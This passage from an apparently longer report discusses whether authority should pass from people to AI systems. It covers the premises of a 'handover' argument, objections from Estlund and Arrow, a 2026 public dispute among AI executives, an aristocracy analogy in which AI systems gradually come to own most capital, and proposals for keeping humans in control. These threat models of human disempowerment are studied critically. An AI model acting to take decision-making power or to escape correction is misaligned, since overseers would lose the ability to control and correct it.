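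Law remains a much stronger check on AI companies than the idea of a decisive lead would suggest. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both companies. They have some of the most capable AI in the world, but they are still subject to subpoenas. Governments can also tax the companies, block their mergers and cut off electricity to a data centre. These measures would be harder to use against a company that a government relies on for its weapons or administration.

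Limits on a single model may achieve less than regulators hope. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. A limit on total computing power would be harder to get around, though a company could still move work to another country.

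Some people inside the AI industry want it to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to do so voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Slowing down would reduce the value of a three-month lead and give courts and parliaments more time to respond. But an agreement among the leading companies might also protect them from competition with one another. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. A government-ordered slowdown would avoid that problem, provided it also applied to the government's own AI projects.

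## Whether people should hand decisions to more capable AI

People might also lose power by giving it away. A handover is a deliberate transfer of decision-making authority from people to AI systems. Some people who build AI expect a handover, and some would welcome one because they think AI would make better decisions.

### The case for a handover

The argument has three premises:

1. In some field, AI makes better decisions than people do.
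2. Worse decisions in that field cost lives.
3. It is wrong to let people go on making the worse decisions when AI could make the better ones.

If all three are true, keeping people in control of that field is wrong. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report on a quarrel among AI executives, attributes similar reasoning to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and others. Amodei rejects applying it to government. Supporters of the argument often begin with an easier case, self-driving cars.

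About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If AI drivers would halve that number, each year of human driving would mean about 20,000 avoidable deaths, and anyone defending it would have to say what justified them. The case for handing over driving is strong because nearly everyone agrees on what good driving is, and crash records can show whether AI does it better. The passenger also still chooses where to go, and a regulator can take the cars off the road after a bad software update. But that case doesn't cover every decision about driving. A town that lowers its speed limit accepts longer trips in exchange for fewer deaths, and its council can't use crash records to determine how much extra travel time a life is worth.

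Suppose an AI system predicts the effects of a national budget far better than the finance ministry does. Bad government certainly causes deaths, so the second premise still holds. The first premise becomes doubtful, because people who agree on every prediction can disagree about which budget is better.

The third premise changes most. It covers the harm that bad decisions do, but not any wrong in taking the decision away from people. A passenger who gives up the steering wheel loses little and has agreed to the ride, but a government's decisions bind everyone, including people who never agreed to let AI make them.

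### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund examined the same argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008), with human experts in place of AI. His reply to an expert who claimed the right to rule was, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepted that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denied that this knowledge entitles them to rule.

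Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Competence still matters in his account, since hardly anyone would accept laws made by tossing a coin, even though that would treat everyone equally. He thinks democracy has authority because it tends to do better than chance and because its justification doesn't require people to agree on who is wise. Similarly, a jury's verdict binds the defendant even though juries make mistakes, while a neighbour who knows for certain who stole a bicycle has no right to lock up the thief.

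AI might weaken one part of this objection. A would-be philosopher king has no test results to show, but an AI system could have decades of public forecasts that anyone could check, which would make its expertise harder to reasonably deny. However, accurate forecasts show only that the system can predict what will happen, and people would still disagree about what to aim for.

John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He worried that people would lose the chance to take part in public decisions and to understand them, which could happen even if a minister signed every one. He thought neither resisting such systems nor finding ways to live with them was likely to work without sacrificing other things people value. Today's models can explain a recommendation in ordinary language, which the algorithms of 2016 mostly couldn't, but the explanation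 may not describe what produced the recommendation, so people may still not understand the decision.

A better answer from defenders of a handover is that people could vote for one. Governments already delegate important decisions to experts. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, because it expected the Bank to do this better than politicians facing an election. The government still chooses the inflation target, and Parliament can take the power back. Voters could authorise an AI system on the same terms, and it would then have legitimacy as well as skill.

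A vote to hand over all decisions permanently would be different, because it would deny later generations the choice that the voters had. No one has proposed a way for most of the world to vote, either. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay on attitudes among AI researchers in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) finds it hard to see what part most people's consent would play, or what democracy would mean after such a handover.

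### A decision that people cannot take back

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. That possibility greatly raises the standard of proof for a deliberate handover. Suppose AI rule would make the world better by an amount G if the system is as good as it seems, and worse by an amount L if it isn't. If p is the chance that it is as good as it seems, the handover does more good than harm on average only if:

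L/G < p/(1 − p)

If people are 95% sure they can trust the system, handing over decisions is worth it on average as long as the possible loss is less than 19 times the possible gain. At 99%, the limit rises to 99 times. If people can cancel the arrangement after a year, the loss is one bad year, and 95% may be plenty. If they can't, the loss could be the whole human future, and a country that is already rich and peaceful might reasonably refuse even at 99%.

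Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who has set out several versions of a handover and, on her reading, seems to favour the most complete one, which he calls "God". If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning it reliably wanted what was good for them, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction. That conclusion is fairly mild if the AI is fully aligned, but Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that it is. A system's good behaviour while people can still switch it off is limited evidence of how it will behave when they can't.

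Refusing to hand decisions to AI can also have irreversible consequences. Patients could die of diseases that AI could have cured, and human governments with nuclear weapons could do permanent damage. The risk to patients is a good reason to let AI do a great deal of medical research, but people can allow that without giving up the right to make laws. The danger of war is a better argument for a complete handover, though it still depends on people trusting the AI more than they trust one another.

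Some people in the industry give a more practical reply. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the dispute, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". Roon says that opposing a handover is easy in principle, but that the organisations that bet most heavily on machines have succeeded most over the last few decades. If he is right, competition may bring about a handover whether or not people ought to want one.

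### Disagreement about what "better" means

Imagine a town that can afford a hospital, a school or a road. Its residents fall into three equal groups, which rank the projects differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Hospital | School | Road |
| Group B | School | Road | Hospital |
| Group C | Road | Hospital | School |

Suppose a town can build a hospital, a school or a road. Two-thirds of residents prefer the hospital to the school, two-thirds prefer the school to the road, and two-thirds prefer the road to the hospital. Whichever project the town builds, two-thirds of residents would have preferred a specific alternative. Even an AI system that knew everyone's rankings perfectly couldn't find the option that the majority wants, because there isn't one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is general. With three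 or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always satisfy a short list of modest conditions.

Human councils face the same problem, and AI could help them with it. It might suggest putting a clinic inside the school, which may be the most useful thing it could do for the town. It might also measure how strongly each group feels, but that requires a judgment about how to weigh one person's strong feelings against another's, which people also dispute. In practice, a council votes, and the losers put up with the result partly because they can try again next year. If residents agreed on a procedure and asked an AI system to carry it out, the system's authority would come from their agreement rather than its skill.

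Defenders of a handover can reasonably reply that people agree on many goals, such as preventing cholera. The case for AI is therefore strongest in medicine and safety, where most people share the goal, and weaker for budgets, schools and borders.

Some philosophers add that people work out what a good life is partly by arguing and deciding together. If so, AI can't find the answer in advance, because there isn't one until people have had the argument. An AI system could predict how the argument would end, but that wouldn't settle the question, just as predicting that two friends will make up after a quarrel doesn't reconcile them. People who skipped the argument also might not feel bound by its predicted result.

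### The dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026 these questions became a public dispute. Some of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and nearly everyone involved works for one of several competing companies.

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He said he despised the consensus. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website adapted from the lecture, Ball notes that the views are his own and not necessarily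 the company's.

Ball pointed out that if believers in this consensus had been told five or ten years ago what AI can do now, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence that they misjudged how quickly AI would displace people, but weaker evidence about how far that displacement will eventually go. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

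In the Axios report of 25 November, Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't judge how many employees hold this view.

Mills also quoted Amodei's public remarks. In February he told the *New York Times* that people will want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society will need time to get used to it. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources, perhaps on principles derived from human values. But he has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge" even where AI would decide better,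 which contradicts the third premise of the case for a handover.

An Anthropic slide made public through litigation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

Amodei replied the same day on X. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and said that efficiency justifies neither autocracy nor handing governance to AI. He called the latter "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He had mixed views on letting AI complete tasks such as driving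 a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, which could save many lives but might also need limits.

Mowshowitz called the Axios framing uncharitable at best and found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed the earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

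Rival executives had defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Altman had already said in August, before the quarrel, that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

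Everyone in the quarrel had commercial reasons to take part. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that its shares fell below their initial price on the day of the quarrel. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in the first Axios report mostly means OpenAI. Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, the AI chief at Microsoft, which also sells AI, agreed with him about the slogans.

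The executives disagree less than the quarrel suggests. Altman also called a gradual handover "a terrible idea", and all these companies sell systems that do increasingly long jobs without supervision. Whether Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task will hold matters more. A task's size doesn't determine whether it counts as governing. Choosing which of two patients gets a liver takes a minute but governs them both, whereas designing a cancer drug is an enormous task that binds nobody. The distinction is useful if "governing" covers any decision that binds people who haven't agreed to it, but then many ordinary office tasks count as governing.

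Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all, whereas every company in the dispute asks the public only how to adjust it. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, but that it would take years. Lovely contrasts this with Amodei's belief that extremely powerful AI could arrive within a year. The criticism is fair, although no democracy has voted on whether to have electricity or the internet either. Supporters of a vote can answer that nobody proposed giving those technologies control over government decisions, such as how to spend public money.

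### Whether losing the central place is a harm

In 1917 Sigmund Freud described three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people were animals, and psychoanalysis, in Freud's view, showed that they weren't masters of their own minds. Some writers expect AI to deliver another blow by showing that human intelligence is nothing special.

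The comparison with Copernicus, Darwin and Freud is reassuring about pride but not about power. A farmer who accepted that the Earth moved still ploughed the same field and owed the same rent. Copernicus and Darwin weakened the authority of churches, but that authority passed to other people. Freud questioned which part of a person makes her decisions, but his patients still decided whom to marry. Handing decisions to AI would change who decides, whatever people thought of themselves.

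People may be central as those who understand, those who decide and those who are served. Losing the first role has been common and often harmless. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, an essay on living with AI that outdoes people, mentions a friend who had Claude work on the fastest possible computer-assisted run through the game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never run the game, but had a world record after a couple of days of prompts. A devoted player would understandably find that dispiriting, but most people live good lives without ever being the best at anything. Being outdone can deprive people of a source of pride or income while leaving their rights intact.

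Losing the power to decide seems worse. If a competent adult's kind and clever family chose her job, her home and her husband, most people would say she had lost something important, even if the family chose well every time. Elon Musk has said that after superintelligence people will be "like pet Labradors". A well-kept Labrador has a pleasant life, but its owner makes the major decisions about that life, including whether it breeds.

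A sceptic could say that people dislike the idea of a family running an adult's life because families usually choose badly, and that our instincts have never had to deal with a guardian who chooses well. People born after a handover to AI might not miss a power they had never held. That may be true, but it doesn't settle much, because the adult might also come to like her family running her life, and we wouldn't conclude that nobody had wronged her. The harm of handing over decisions can probably be outweighed, though. Someone who insists that people keep every decision whatever the consequences has to justify this to those who would die as a result, and a person who gladly lets AI choose her medicine has not given up her freedom.

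### What happened to the aristocrats

Some defenders of AI argue that a peaceful loss of human power could be good. They compare it to the decline of Europe's aristocracies. Industrial growth made landowners less important, but it also increased total wealth, so many of them still lived very comfortably and most other people became much better off. Few people today would undo that change for the aristocrats' sake. The defenders argue that people could likewise lose their dominant position to AI but keep their property and trade with AI systems to mutual advantage, much as pensioners live on savings and investments. They add that AI systems might be conscious, in which case an impartial person should judge the change by whether it was good for both AI systems and people.

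The argument is serious, partly because it doesn't assume AI will share human goals. A person is already far weaker than the rest of society put together, and relies on the law for protection. The defenders ask why the law couldn't protect people from AI in the same way.

The first weakness is that the history is mixed. British aristocrats gave up power slowly and mostly peacefully. In 1911 the House of Lords lost the power to permanently block most laws, but its members kept their houses. The French and Russian aristocracies lost land, and many of their members were killed. Each aristocracy's fate depended on how its successors chose to treat it, so the history offers little reassurance to people considering a handover to AI.

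Aristocrats also lost power to other humans. The newcomers needed the same food, air and laws against murder, and their children could marry the aristocrats' children. A law that protected a factory worker's savings also protected a duke's. AI systems that didn't need clean air or human courts would have less reason to maintain them. Critics of the argument ask whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system to keep people out of their forests.

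The comparison with pensioners also has an arithmetic problem. Suppose people own 95% of the world's capital and AI systems own 5%, and both earn 6% a year. People spend most of what they earn, so their wealth grows by 2% a year, while AI systems reinvest everything. After 77 years the AI systems would own more than half, or sooner if they also earned a higher return. People would be over four times as rich as at the start, so they might not object, but their control would shrink every year. Governments could prevent this by refusing to let AI systems own property, but then whoever owned the systems would gain instead.

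Finally, the decline of the aristocracy was good largely because millions of other people gained. The moral comparison with AI has some force only if AI systems are conscious, because otherwise they gain nothing. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether they are, so it would be reckless to make a permanent decision that depends on the answer.

### Keeping authority with people

People could delegate some decisions to very capable AI and reserve others for themselves. The Bank of England offers one model, in which elected politicians choose the goal, experts choose the means and Parliament can change the arrangement. An AI system could run a country's electricity grid on the same terms. But if no engineer could run the grid without the AI, Parliament would have little real power to dismiss it. Airlines have a smaller version of this problem. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged them to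 have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that reliance on autopilots was weakening pilots' skills.

Some decisions may be too important to delegate at all. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Amodei also suggests a limit on letting AI build the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. This limit deserves priority because systems that design their successors could undermine all the others.

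Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, proposes that high-stakes AI actions affecting bystanders' safety or property should be traceable to a responsible person or human-controlled organisation. He also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings, and admits that his principles are in tension. Traceability would help the woman whose housing benefit an AI agent wrongly cancelled know whom to take to court, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone had thought about her case before the agent acted.

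#### A citizens' assembly for AI

Limits on a single company or country are hard to maintain if its rivals ignore them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of AI development. A citizens' assembly usually consists of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. This one would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

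Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The stag stands for an AI race slow enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a hare is worth 6. A hunter who stays while someone else leaves gets nothing, so staying is the better choice only if the chance that all the others stay is above 60%. With five other hunters who are each 90% likely to stay, independently of one another, that chance is 0.9^5, or 59%. Each hunter then does better by leaving, even though they all prefer the stag and each of the others is likely to stay. If each were 95% likely to stay, the chance would be 77%, and staying would be the better choice.

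So the hunters need assurance more than punishment. Landemore and Tang think this requires a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' definitions of risk can't reassure a rival government. An assembly that belonged to no company or country might be more credible.

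The comparison to a hunt fails if someone thinks a lead would be worth more than shared safety. If leaving the hunt brought 15 instead of 6, a hunter would leave even when sure that the others would stay. Landemore and Tang reply that such a lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. Not every company or general will believe that, and the assembly would have to persuade those who don't.

National citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. Ireland's, made up of 99 citizens and chaired by a judge, recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In 2019, France asked 150 citizens for climate policies. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on unfiltered, but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. The Irish assembly advised a parliament that could call a binding referendum, but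 a global assembly would have no such parliament, and its Chinese members might not be free to criticise their government. It could still give a say to people in countries without a leading AI company, who otherwise have almost none.

Mowshowitz doubts that any arrangement of this kind would survive superintelligence. Apart from not building superintelligent AI, he thinks every alternative to a handover he has seen is worse or too unstable to last. He may be right about systems far beyond human ability, since a supervisor who can't follow a decision can't do much to correct it. The case is different for AI that is somewhat better than human experts, because parliaments, courts and central banks already supervise people who know more than they do. But this supervision is slow, so a rule that a named person must approve each important decision would do a company little harm if all its rivals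 had to follow it, but could ruin the company if they didn't.
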